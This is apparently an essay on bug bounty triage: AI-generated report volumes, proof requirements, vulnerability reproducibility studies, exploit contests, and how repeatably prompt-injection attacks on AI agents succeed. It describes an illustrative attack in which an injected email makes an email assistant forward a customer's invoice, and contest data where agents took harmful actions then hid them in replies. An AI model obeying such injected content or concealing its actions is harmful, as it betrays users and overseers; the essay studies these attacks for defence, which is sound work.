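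The team's workload did not fall as reports improved. By late May it was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote in daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his days on them. So the project stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July. No emergency followed, and the team didn't have to register any vulnerabilities during the break. In daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg expected a backlog afterward with more duplicates than usual, and said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

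Since October 26, curl has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them. Only reports of high and critical flaws stay private. Over the last few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity. Attackers now have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws before a fix ships, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid.

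CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google's open-source program announced in March 2026 that it would require "higher-quality proof" for some reports. One accepted form was a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software by feeding it unusual inputs. Another, according to Martin, was a fix that the project had already adopted. On October 1, Google stopped taking product vulnerabilities through the program. According to Markovic, the company attributed the change to a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority" of which were invalid.

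The March requirement evidently did not stop the invalid reports, perhaps mainly because it covered only some reward tiers. Another reason is that people can still send reports that don't meet a written requirement, or whose demonstrations prove nothing, and someone has to review them. A proof requirement saves the most time when a program can run the demonstration automatically before an engineer opens the report.

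The pause was narrower than some headlines implied. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the pause does not affect reports about the software supply chain, and that flaws closely linked to Google's AI products already went to a separate program. Google also pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to open-source projects, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

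Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once and imposed waiting periods, according to a Financial Times story summarized in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026). The Italian startup Bynario said it had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks. One was an exploit in Screen Sharing that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, with an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000. When Bynario tried to report it, Apple's system blocked the submission because the startup had reached its limit.

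Apple's cap applies regardless of evidence, unlike a proof requirement, so a working exploit waits behind whatever its finder submitted earlier. Bynario could have held back its weaker findings, and researchers may learn to do so under the cap. But a researcher with only a few open slots will probably also hold back an intermittent flaw, because it is more likely to stay in the queue while staff try to reproduce it.

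### Past decisions and reputation

When staff don't have time to check everything, they need a way to decide which reports deserve more attention. Elastic uses past acceptance rates, which are in single digits for some categories of flaw and above 50% for others. Its tool requires stronger evidence in categories that engineers have rarely accepted, but it doesn't automatically reject any category. Elastic says its triage rules, which include these rates, improved accuracy more than any other change.

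This is reasonable if a low acceptance rate means that few of the reports were true. But the rate will also be low if the flaws were real but hard to confirm. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports of intermittent agent failures are genuine, but triagers try each one once and confirm only 5. Someone who treats the 5% acceptance rate as the share of genuine reports starts with odds of 19 to 1 against the next report. To reach even odds, they need evidence 19 times as likely to accompany a real flaw as a false report. If they started from the true rate of 20%, they would need evidence only 4 times as likely.

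The reviewer would therefore demand nearly five times as much evidence for the flaws that are hardest to demonstrate. More genuine reports would fail, the acceptance rate would drop further, and the next reviewer would be even stricter. Elastic's tool doesn't apply this formula, and for now Elastic doesn't feed new decisions back into the rules, so its acceptance rates can't keep falling this way by themselves. Elastic does plan to add that feedback, and engineers would then be adding decisions that the tool's recommendations had influenced.

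Elastic has found that the tool was too strict with one category, cross-site scripting attacks, in which a website runs an attacker's script in another user's browser. When its engineers ran the tool on their full history of over 3,300 reports, it rejected more valid reports of these attacks than they had expected. They noticed because people had already accepted those reports. If people had wrongly rejected them too, the tool's rejections would have counted as correct.

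The tool can recommend accepting a report "as theoretical" instead of reproducing it, which could offset the effect of a proof requirement. Elastic calls a flaw theoretical when it requires conditions that are unlikely in real use. A similar option for agent vulnerabilities would let a program record a credible failure that its staff couldn't reproduce, so that later reports of the same failure could add to the evidence. But the label doesn't fit the invoice attack well, because that attack works on 15% of attempts under ordinary conditions. Elastic doesn't say how often it accepts reports as theoretical or whether it pays for them.

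Reviewers may also rely on who sent the report. Zheng and colleagues compared 259 matched pairs of reports. Reviewers favored the reporter with the higher reputation in 155 pairs and the one with the lower reputation in 66, and the reporters had equal reputations in the other 38. The researchers also trained a small language model to predict from a report's text whether reviewers had accepted it. When the model predicted rejection, reviewers had accepted 59% of the reports from reporters with above-median reputation and 31% of the reports from everyone else. When it predicted acceptance, reviewers had rejected 5% of the reports from the higher-reputation group and 13% of the others.

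Zheng and colleagues interpret this as leniency toward trusted reporters. That may be right, but the model processed only text, and experienced reporters may attach better videos or screenshots. Reputation is also partly a result of acceptance, because HackerOne's points depend on how programs close a reporter's earlier reports. Reputation and acceptance would therefore correlate somewhat even if reviewers never looked at a reporter's score.

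The sample is a more serious limitation. Zheng and colleagues could study only reports that HackerOne's users had made public. Of those, 14% were invalid, whereas about 85% of reports to curl are not confirmed as vulnerabilities. Public reports are therefore a poor guide to what triagers normally see, and the study omits genuine flaws that a program wrongly rejected and nobody disclosed.

A proof requirement probably makes reputation less important for exploits that work every time. If an unknown researcher sends one and it runs, staff don't need to trust her. But the finder of the invoice attack reports six successes in forty attempts, so staff could try it three times and fail each time, and her claim could still be true. Unless they are willing to run the attack many more times, they may well judge the report by her track record.

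### When AI can write the exploit

*Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) is sympathetic to the people who make these decisions. Casey Ellis helped build Bugcrowd, where he and his colleagues designed triage queues so that reviewers would almost never dismiss a real vulnerability. Obvious junk is quick to close, but a plausible report can take a skilled person an hour to disprove. Under that design, reviewers give each plausible report the benefit of the doubt, which worked while such time-consuming reports were rare.

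Ellis describes a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's queue, where submissions have risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported issue doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but that is still about 2,400 reports a month, which take engineers at least that many hours. With a tenth as many submissions, even the peak rate would have required a minimum of only about 420 hours a month.

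Ellis still thinks the principle behind the old queues is right. Wrongly rejecting a report is worse than spending an hour on a false alarm, because it leaves the flaw in place and may teach the researcher that reporting isn't worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw may not report it. Ellis accepts limits on submissions as a way to gain time, but thinks they're the wrong long-term answer because a real vulnerability needs to be reported no matter who finds it.

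His comparison suggests a way to evaluate a proof requirement. Suppose a program gets 100 plausible reports, 15 of them real, and spends an hour on each. A new requirement keeps out 70 of the false reports and 3 of the real ones. The program saves 73 hours and misses three vulnerabilities, or about 24 hours saved for each one missed. That might be a good trade if the three are minor, and a terrible one if they include the invoice attack. In practice, the program can measure only the time saved, because it can't count the vulnerabilities it missed.

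Martin doubts that requiring proof can rescue bounties. In his view, a report was always a stand-in for a real, exploitable bug, and it worked tolerably well only because a convincing one took hours to write. Demanding proof removes the fake reports, but genuine ones still arrive faster than anyone can fix them. He cites HackerOne figures showing that submissions rose about 76% in the year to March 2026, while the backlog of confirmed but unfixed vulnerabilities grew 21-fold. He proposes paying for fixes.

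Curl's experience supports Martin on volume, but Google's is less clear. Martin counts Google as a case where proof didn't help, yet Google's stated complaint was about invalid reports. That suggests the proof requirement wasn't enforced or covered too little. It doesn't show that valid reports had overwhelmed the program.

The requirement also filters reports less well when exploits are easy to produce. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that AI-written reports now often include good reproducers, which used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now take "just a prompt or two". When a proof of concept took days to build, people usually sent one only if they thought the problem was worth that time. A reproducer made in minutes still shows that the behavior occurs, but it is no longer much evidence that anyone considers the problem important.

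A reproducible bug may not be a vulnerability. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) reports that the curl team examined 45 findings from an AI scanner, confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was wrong. About 43% of the reports that people had sent to curl earlier in the year also described ordinary bugs. The team still had to separate the vulnerabilities from the ordinary bugs, and Stenberg finds that AI tools, like human reporters, do this poorly.

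Some findings are easy to demonstrate but would almost never come up in practice. Stenberg complains about what he calls "crazy combos", in which an AI tries strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would use that combination, or its developers would notice the problem at once. A rule that requires only a repeatable demonstration would let these reports through, while GitHub's requirement to demonstrate impact would stop many of them.

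For agents, this could make the bias worse. AI makes it easier to prove flaws that appear on every run, so reports of them will multiply and take up more of the engineers' time. AI can also make repeated testing easier. A script could run the invoice attack four hundred times overnight, and Program B could use the results, but Program A would still go by its own staff's three attempts.

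## Which software vulnerabilities come with a working exploit

Few programs publish the reports they reject, and the record on agents is only a few years old, while ordinary software has a much longer public record. The same input usually gives the same result in ordinary software. If some kinds of flaw are harder to demonstrate even there, a proof requirement could easily favor some kinds of agent flaw over others.

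### Public demonstrations by type of flaw

The main public record of software vulnerabilities is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which gives each disclosed vulnerability a number. An entry often describes a flaw without demonstrating it. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the 234,982 entries on the list as of July 2024 with 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 public sources, such as Exploit Database and GitHub. They found at least one report for 49,667 entries (21.1%).

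They then compared coverage across a standard list of 25 dangerous types of flaw. These are the five types with the highest coverage and the five with the lowest:

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | The program runs code that an attacker supplies | 43.8% |
| SQL injection | An attacker's input changes a database command | 38.7% |
| Path traversal | An attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder | 32.8% |
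| Use after free | The program uses memory it has already released | 28.1% |
| Buffer overflow | The program goes past the limits of a block of memory | 27.8% |
| Incorrect authorization | The program checks a user's permissions wrongly | 14.2% |
| Improper privilege management | The program gives a user too much power | 13.3% |
| Null pointer dereference | The program tries to use an empty memory address | 13.1% |
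| Command injection | An attacker's input changes a system command | 10.7% |
| Out-of-bounds read | The program reads memory it shouldn't | 10.3% |

Dang and colleagues suggest that the top-ranked vulnerability types are easy to exploit, do serious damage and have attracted a lot of research. Exploits within each type also resemble one another. For example, many SQL injection attacks use the same few strings of text, so a researcher can often adapt an old exploit.

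Some of the flaws least likely to come with a working exploit depend on exact system settings. The paper describes two privilege flaws with similar profiles that needed very different demonstrations because each relied on particular requests to the operating system. An out-of-bounds read poses another problem because it often has no visible effect. The program may keep running while it leaks a little data that is useful only as part of a larger attack.

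These explanations don't account well for the low coverage of command injection. Dang and colleagues say code injection is somewhat easier because the attacker can do anything the injected language allows, but this difference seems too small to explain a fourfold gap in coverage. They also say researchers have overlooked command injection, which would mean its coverage is low more because of neglect than difficulty.

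The overall figure, 21.1%, is probably too low. Only 18.5% of the proof-of-concept reports carried a CVE number, so some of the others may demonstrate flaws that the study counted as having no demonstration. More than 11,000 references led to SecurityFocus, which its owners no longer maintain. Some companies also keep demonstrations private so attackers can't use them. If these gaps are larger for some types of flaw than for others, the ranking in the table could be wrong too.

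Coverage also rises with severity. Under an older version of the CVSS scale, it was 11.5% for low-severity flaws and 29.7% for high-severity ones. Under a newer version, it ranged from 4.1% for low to 13.9% for critical. Even the figure for critical flaws is below the overall average, probably because the newer version covers mostly recent flaws, and people have had less time to publish demonstrations of them.

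Coverage also differed by product, at 19.2% for Apple's iOS and 0.5% for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The difficulty of demonstrating a flaw is unlikely to explain all of this gap. Attackers also care more about phones, and people may publish TensorFlow demonstrations in places the study didn't search.

### When the first attempt fails

Dang and colleagues also tested whether published demonstrations work. They took a random sample of 150 vulnerabilities, each with at least one proof-of-concept report, and had two groups of security researchers try to reproduce all of them. At first the researchers could use only the reports, and they reproduced 42 of the vulnerabilities (28%).

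The researchers could then use their own expertise, other reports and AI tools, which added 76 successes, for a total of 118, or 79%. In 37 of the 76, an AI model worked out details that the report had omitted, and in 27 the researchers combined several reports on the same flaw. The rest needed help with error messages or an attack rewritten for a newer system.

The results depended heavily on how the flaw was triggered. Some reports include code to run, while others give a web address, text to enter or steps to follow on a screen.

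| How the report triggers the flaw | Worked from the report alone | Worked after more effort | Never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| By running code (83 flaws) | 34 (41.0%) | 45 (54.2%) | 4 (4.8%) |
| By interaction (67 flaws) | 8 (11.9%) | 31 (46.3%) | 28 (41.8%) |

These percentages come from the counts. The paper prints 51.0% for the first cell, but 34 of 83 is 41.0%.

Interactive demonstrations also took longer, averaging 5.5 hours compared with 3, excluding software setup. Dang and colleagues think the people who write these demonstrations often assume that the reader knows the system. One report gave the text of an attack but not the path for delivering it.

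A company checking reports about its own product would probably reproduce more of the interactive flaws than the researchers did, because it should have the source code and the old versions. Of the 32 flaws that nobody could reproduce, 22 were not reproduced because the researchers couldn't set up the software. Some of it was closed-source, and some vulnerable versions were no longer available online. The paper doesn't say how many of those 22 were interactive, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

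An earlier study, *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018), avoided part of this problem by using only software with available source code. Five experienced analysts spent 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 memory errors in Linux software. They first followed a fixed procedure, using defaults for routine details that a report omitted, such as a version of Linux from around the year of the report.

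Using one website at a time, they reproduced between 4.5% (SecurityTracker) and 43.8% (OpenWall) of the vulnerabilities. When they combined everything they could find about each vulnerability, they reproduced 202 of the 368, or 54.9%. They then dropped the fixed procedure and spent another 2,000 hours debugging the failures, which raised the total to 353, or 95.9%.

Of the 166 flaws that could not be reproduced under the fixed procedure, 151 turned out to be reproducible, and each took about 13 hours. Often the obstacle was small. One flaw in the programming language PHP appeared only when PHP was built with support for a particular graphics library. Without that support, the demonstration produced an error that gave no sign of a vulnerability. In 33 cases, the proof-of-concept file contained mistakes.

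Asking reporters for more information would help only if they were asked for the right information. Among the 202 flaws that the analysts reproduced under the fixed procedure, 94% of the reports lacked configuration details, but the defaults were good enough. The method of triggering the flaw mattered far more, and was missing for 7% of the flaws they reproduced and 50% of those they failed to reproduce.

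The completeness of a report can therefore be a poor guide to whether its flaw can be reproduced. Dang and colleagues found that reports in Red Hat's Bugzilla, which has 29 set fields, contained about 80% of the components they looked for, while OpenWall's free-form reports contained 23%. Yet Mu and colleagues reproduced the flaws in 9.7% of the reports from Bugzilla and 43.8% of those from OpenWall. The two studies used different samples, and much of OpenWall's shortfall in completeness came from missing titles, authors and dates, which don't help reproduce a flaw.

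### What a failed attempt means for a triager

Mu and colleagues describe a Facebook user who found a way to post on anyone's timeline. Facebook's engineers ignored his report because it lacked the detail needed to reproduce the problem. They took it seriously after someone used the flaw to post on the chief executive's timeline.

A triager who rejects every report that a first attempt fails to confirm will often reject real vulnerabilities, although most of the rejected reports may still be false. The two studies started with published vulnerabilities, nearly all of them real, whereas only about 15% of reports to curl turn out to be vulnerabilities. Suppose a program gets 100 reports, 15 of them real, and a first attempt confirms 28% of the real ones, as in the trial by Dang and colleagues, and none of the false ones. The triager accepts about 4 reports and rejects the other 96, of which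 about 11 are real.

In this example, a failed attempt to reproduce a report lowers the chance that it is real only from 15% to about 11%. With the 54.9% success rate that Mu and colleagues got from pooled information, the chance falls to about 7%. A failed attempt is therefore much weaker evidence against a report than the word "unreproducible" implies.

A triager in a bounty program can also ask the reporter for help, which the researchers in these studies did not do. This should let triagers reproduce many vulnerabilities whose reports omit a step. Mu and colleagues therefore say that their results may not directly reflect private bounty programs. But few triagers can spend 13 hours on a report that looks doubtful.

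Mu and colleagues had less success reproducing flaws that scored above 8 out of 10 for severity, which in their experience often need unusual conditions. Success also varied by type under the fixed procedure, from 40% or less for stack overflows to over 70% for format string flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's text as formatting instructions.

New kinds of flaw are probably at a further disadvantage. In 74 cases, the default way of triggering the flaw was wrong, and the analysts solved 68 of these by reading reports of similar flaws. Someone checking an unfamiliar attack on an agent may find no such reports.

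### Difficulty or lack of interest

Mu and colleagues found the most severe flaws harder to reproduce, yet severe flaws are more likely to have a public demonstration, probably because people work harder on flaws that matter to them. A flaw may therefore lack a public demonstration because it is hard to demonstrate or because nobody has tried. Putting similar effort into every flaw is one way to distinguish these cases, and AI has made that practical.

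In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 100 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. People had already exploited all of them in kernelCTF, a Google program that pays for kernel exploits. The agent got the code change that fixed each flaw and up to ten hours to make the unfixed kernel crash.

Of the 100 flaws, 24 were race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way. The agent reproduced 7 of these (29%) and 49 of the other 76 (64%). A weaker model scored about 9 percentage points lower on both groups, so the gap between the groups was about the same for both models. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

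This is good evidence that flaws that depend on timing are harder to demonstrate, even when people have shown that they matter. The true gap could be larger, because someone had managed to exploit every race condition in the sample, and the hardest ones may never have reached the program.

The experiment also shows that the coverage figures can be misleading. Use-after-free flaws have nearly three times the public coverage of out-of-bounds reads. But Pu and colleagues' agent reproduced only 42 of 82 flaws in which the kernel used or released memory it had already released, compared with 14 of 16 in which it went outside a block of memory. The second group may include writes as well as reads, and writes tend to be easier to detect. Even so, use-after-free flaws probably have high coverage more because they interest attackers than because they are easy to reproduce.

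A single attempt was an unreliable test, even with the same agent and the same set of flaws. Pu and colleagues ran the stronger model twice on all 100 flaws, and it succeeded on 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. The result changed between runs for 18 flaws, and the model succeeded on 63 in at least one run. A program that judged these reports by a single automated run would have decided some of them by luck.

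Access-control flaws seem laborious but not especially difficult to demonstrate. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, explain that a tester may first have to log in as one user and create something that belongs to that user, then log in as someone else and try to reach it. Their AI system prepares this starting state in a separate step before it attempts the attack. It reproduced 59% of the web vulnerabilities in a sample they chose for its complicated cases.

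Another automated system, *CVE-Factory* (2026), succeeded with more than 75% of access-control flaws, well above its overall rate. Yet public coverage of incorrect authorization, a closely related type, is only 14.2%. Researchers may have found these demonstrations too tedious to write and publish. If so, AI could remove much of the disadvantage that a proof requirement creates for these flaws.

Automated demonstrations need checking. *CVE-Factory* reported 499 successes out of 554 vulnerabilities, but 187 of those failed a manual check. In 94 cases the system had built a mock version of the software and demonstrated the flaw on that. False successes were especially common for SQL injection, at 38%. The success rate for cross-site scripting was high, at 69.5%, because a checker only has to inspect the web server's response.

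The setup a vulnerability requires also affects whether AI agents can demonstrate it. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), agents had their highest success rate, 63%, on prototype pollution, a flaw in JavaScript libraries. The study attributes the differences between vulnerability types partly to the complexity of the environment each one needs.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) gives the clearest sign that a vulnerability may lack a demonstration only because no one has put in the effort to produce one. Its system reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities, and 231 of those 428 had no proof of concept available. Many of its failures had ordinary causes. For example, it could not build any of the vulnerable versions of Discourse, online forum software, because the setup instructions were on an outside website that it couldn't open.

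These studies show that some kinds of flaw take much more work to demonstrate than others, but none of them measures the effect of a proof requirement. Companies and researchers can add a flaw to the CVE list without publishing a demonstration, and the experiments began with flaws that someone had already found. When a program requires a demonstration, whether reporters produce one or give up depends on the reward and their tools as well as the amount of work.

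### Programs that pay only for exploits

Google has run several programs in which a researcher must break into a live system and retrieve secret text called a flag. The flag proves that the exploit worked, so staff don't have to judge whether a flaw could be exploited in theory.

In June 2023, Google reported that 60% of submissions to its Linux kernel exploit program over the previous year had exploited one part of Linux, io_uring, which speeds up reading and writing data. Google had paid about $1 million for io_uring exploits, out of $1.8 million since the program began. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defenses used io_uring.

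Requiring working exploits could well produce this kind of concentration. Google said io_uring was fairly new, still had severe vulnerabilities, and offered "strong exploitation primitives", meaning a flaw there gives an attacker useful tools for the rest of the attack. A similar flaw elsewhere in the kernel might be harder to turn into a full exploit. Google also published details of vulnerabilities and exploitation techniques, so researchers could learn from earlier winners and look in the same place.

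But Google did not report what share of all kernel flaws were in io_uring, which is needed to tell how far the program over-represented it. Over-representation would not necessarily have been a fault, because the program was meant to find out how attackers could break in, and Google used the findings to limit io_uring in its own products.

Google's relaunch of the program as kernelCTF suggests that scope and pay mattered a great deal. When the main target ran Linux 6.1, Google disabled io_uring on it, and on another target, using io_uring halved the $21,000 reward. In Pu and colleagues' later sample of 100 kernelCTF flaws, 84 were in two networking parts of the kernel and at most 9 could have been in io_uring. Researchers still had to capture a flag, so the proof requirement alone can't explain which part of the kernel they chose.

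Those rules also penalize unreliable exploits less than a simple threshold would. On the main target, a successful exploit earned a base reward of $21,337, and Google added $10,000 if it stole the flag in at least 90% of automated runs. With all bonuses, the maximum reward was $71,337. An exploit that worked 60% of the time would therefore earn 14% less than a reliable one if both qualified for every other bonus, and 32% less if they qualified for none.

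A second target had a strict minimum success rate of 70%. The rules gave the target's defense as the reason. This defense places data in memory at random, so an exploit might occasionally succeed by guessing correctly. Google wanted to learn whether exploits could bypass the defense, and a high success rate is good evidence that they do. The same reasoning wouldn't justify a 70% minimum in a program meant to find every way an attacker could get in.

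v8CTF is Google's program for exploits of the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. According to SecurityWeek, Google encouraged anyone who found a new flaw to report it to the ordinary Chrome bounty program first. The finder could then submit a working exploit to v8CTF for another $10,000. This way, Google would still hear about the flaw even if the finder couldn't write an exploit and missed the second payment.

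### Timing and luck in exploit contests

Pwn2Own, a contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, requires researchers to break into fully updated products in front of the organizers. Under the rules for the May 2026 contest in Berlin, each contestant had three attempts of up to ten minutes each, all within half an hour, and had to succeed only once. After a failed attempt, contestants could give up a later one to repair their exploit.

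The rules don't exclude attacks that depend on timing. They define an attempt by its length, so an exploit can try repeatedly within one attempt, which can greatly help such attacks. If an exploit for a race condition works only 1% of the time, but each try takes about a second and does no damage when it fails, it can try 500 times in a little over eight minutes. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is over 99%. An exploit that crashes the target whenever it fails doesn't benefit, because the rules don't allow a reboot during an attempt.

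*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) describes two winning entries from the first day that involved race conditions. One gave its user greater control of a Red Hat Linux workstation and won $20,000. The other combined a race condition with a second flaw to break into Chroma, a database for AI applications. So requiring a live exploit demonstration does not exclude race conditions, provided the contestant can try enough times.

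Contestants withdrew 5 of the 49 entries over the three days. Of the other 44, 36 worked on stage and 8 did not work in time. Childs counted 47 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the successful entries. On the second day, he reported failures against Safari, SharePoint, Red Hat Linux and Firefox. He doesn't explain them, and the cause could have been bad luck, a difference in the software or a mistake. The failed entries won nothing, even if the flaws behind them were real.

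Requiring a live demonstration also limits how many entries a contest can take. According to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026), the organizers closed registration early because their staff had to test every exploit live and could not handle any more. It was reportedly the first time in 19 years that the contest had reached capacity.

The Berlin contest had a category for coding agents, and 10 of its 11 entries worked on stage, though several used flaws that were already known. The rules encouraged a much higher success rate than the invoice attack's 15%. An entry had to run the attacker's code outside the agent's permitted area, which favors flaws in the software around the model. Those flaws may work every time once an attacker finds them. The invoice attack would not have qualified, because it steals a document without running any code.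 If it had been allowed, it would have had about a 39% chance of working in three attempts with one email each, and better odds if the attacker could send many emails in each ten-minute attempt.

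## How often the same attack on an agent succeeds again

Anyone who triages the invoice attack needs to know how often an attack that has worked once will work again. Most published success rates instead measure how often attackers succeed when they can change the attack after each failure. Only a few studies have re-run successful attacks unchanged.

### What contests count

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Contestants controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a web page,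 and knew which harmful action they had to cause.

These rates can't show whether an attack would work a second time, because Dziemian and colleagues removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario before calculating them. Removing repeats makes sense for counting distinct attacks, but it discards the evidence a triager would want. About one in 200 of the distinct attacks that people tried on Opus 4.5 worked, and each successful attack might work every time or hardly ever.

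The contest also defined success more strictly than a bounty program would need to. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and then hide it in its reply to the user, even though sending a customer's invoice to a thief does harm whether or not the agent discloses it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, it hid the action about 53% of the time, while Opus 4.5 did so only 24% of the time. Opus 4.5 therefore took the harmful action about four times as often as its attack success rate suggests.

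Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a report on how it tested a model, describes a one-week contest in which contestants attacked agents in 11 new scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.19% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8) to 14.29%, with GPT-5.5 at 3.08% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 6.66%. Contestants could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, so they had little reason to check whether it would work again.

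### One attempt and many

Some tests measure the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) measured this using attacks from an earlier contest, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. On a selected set of those attacks, most models' failure rates approached 100% within ten queries. Claude models have since become so resistant to these attacks that Anthropic has stopped using the attacks as a benchmark.

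Its replacement draws on Gray Swan's newer contests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 used 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, in 37 scenarios. The card defines success as the probability that an attacker "finds a successful attack" within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, which suggests the attacker may use a different attack each time. The table adds earlier results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. The fourth column shows the expected result if every attempt had the same chance of success.

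| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | Many attempts at equal chances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
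| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1% | Anthropic, September 2026 |

In the first three rows, extra attempts helped much less than they would have if the attacker had the same chance of success in every scenario. The attacker must have succeeded often in some scenarios and rarely or never in others. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, too few to show such a pattern.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had a single score, based on known attacks, and Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI later published results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked,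 but those that arrived through tools and outside content, like the invoice attack, worked more often.

### Repeating an attack on the same model

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an early test of repeated attacks on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported the results on its *Technical Blog* in January 2025. The attacks had five goals, which ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

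About a fifth of the attacks apparently never worked in 25 attempts, whereas practically all of them would have worked at least once if every attempt had a 57% chance. Dividing 57 by 80 suggests that the rest succeeded on roughly 71% of attempts. A triager who tried one of those three times would probably have seen it work at least once. But this was an old model, and newer agents are much harder to attack.

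Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against the same models, choosing up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Many failed the second time. At least 50% worked again on the Claude and GPT models, about the same as on some of the weakest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The few successes against the strongest models were therefore not mostly flukes, although the evidence for Opus 4.5 comes from only 44 attacks.

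The contest's definition of success probably makes these attacks look less repeatable than they are. If an attack made the agent steal a file on both runs, but the agent mentioned the theft in its second reply, the second run would usually have counted as a failure. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that testing an attack only once per model can give unreliable results. They recommend repeated runs but judged them impractical at the scale of the contest.

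### Later versions and other models

A developer may replace the model while a report is waiting for review, so staff may test the attack on a later version. Dziemian and colleagues ran the same 2,679 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Of these attacks, 45% worked on the older model and 16% on the newer one. Part of the gap is due to selection, since some of the attacks were included because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

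An attack can fail on a new version of a model even though the developer hasn't fixed the weakness behind it. CAISI found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, with the strongest succeeding only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the upgraded model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it. Someone who had closed a report because the old attack stopped working would have missed that the model was still vulnerable.

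Whether an attack works on a different company's model depends heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that some attacks carry over because models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

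In one case, a single contestant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A program that judged each attack separately might reject several as unreliable, but if it pooled them, it would have good evidence of a common weakness. However, a success on one company's model is weak evidence about another's, especially when the second model is more robust.

### What fixed settings can and can't repeat

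Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can avoid the batching and unannounced updates that affect hosted models. If they also fix the random choices, the model should produce the same output each time.

Even perfect repeatability wouldn't show how often an attack succeeds in ordinary use. With a fixed inbox and no randomness, the email assistant would forward the invoice either every time or never. A reporter could try different inboxes until she found one where the attack always worked, then present a 100% success rate. Customers with other inboxes, using the assistant's normal settings, might face a 15% risk. To measure the risk to customers, a program therefore has to test the product as they use it.

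The service may also switch to a different model partway through. Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen requests for dangerous content, can pass a request meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model. In Anthropic's September tests of browser agents without prompt injection safeguards, the classifiers passed about 16% of attempts to the older model, Opus 4.8, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded on about 17% of them, compared with under 1% of the attempts that Fable 5.1 handled alone.

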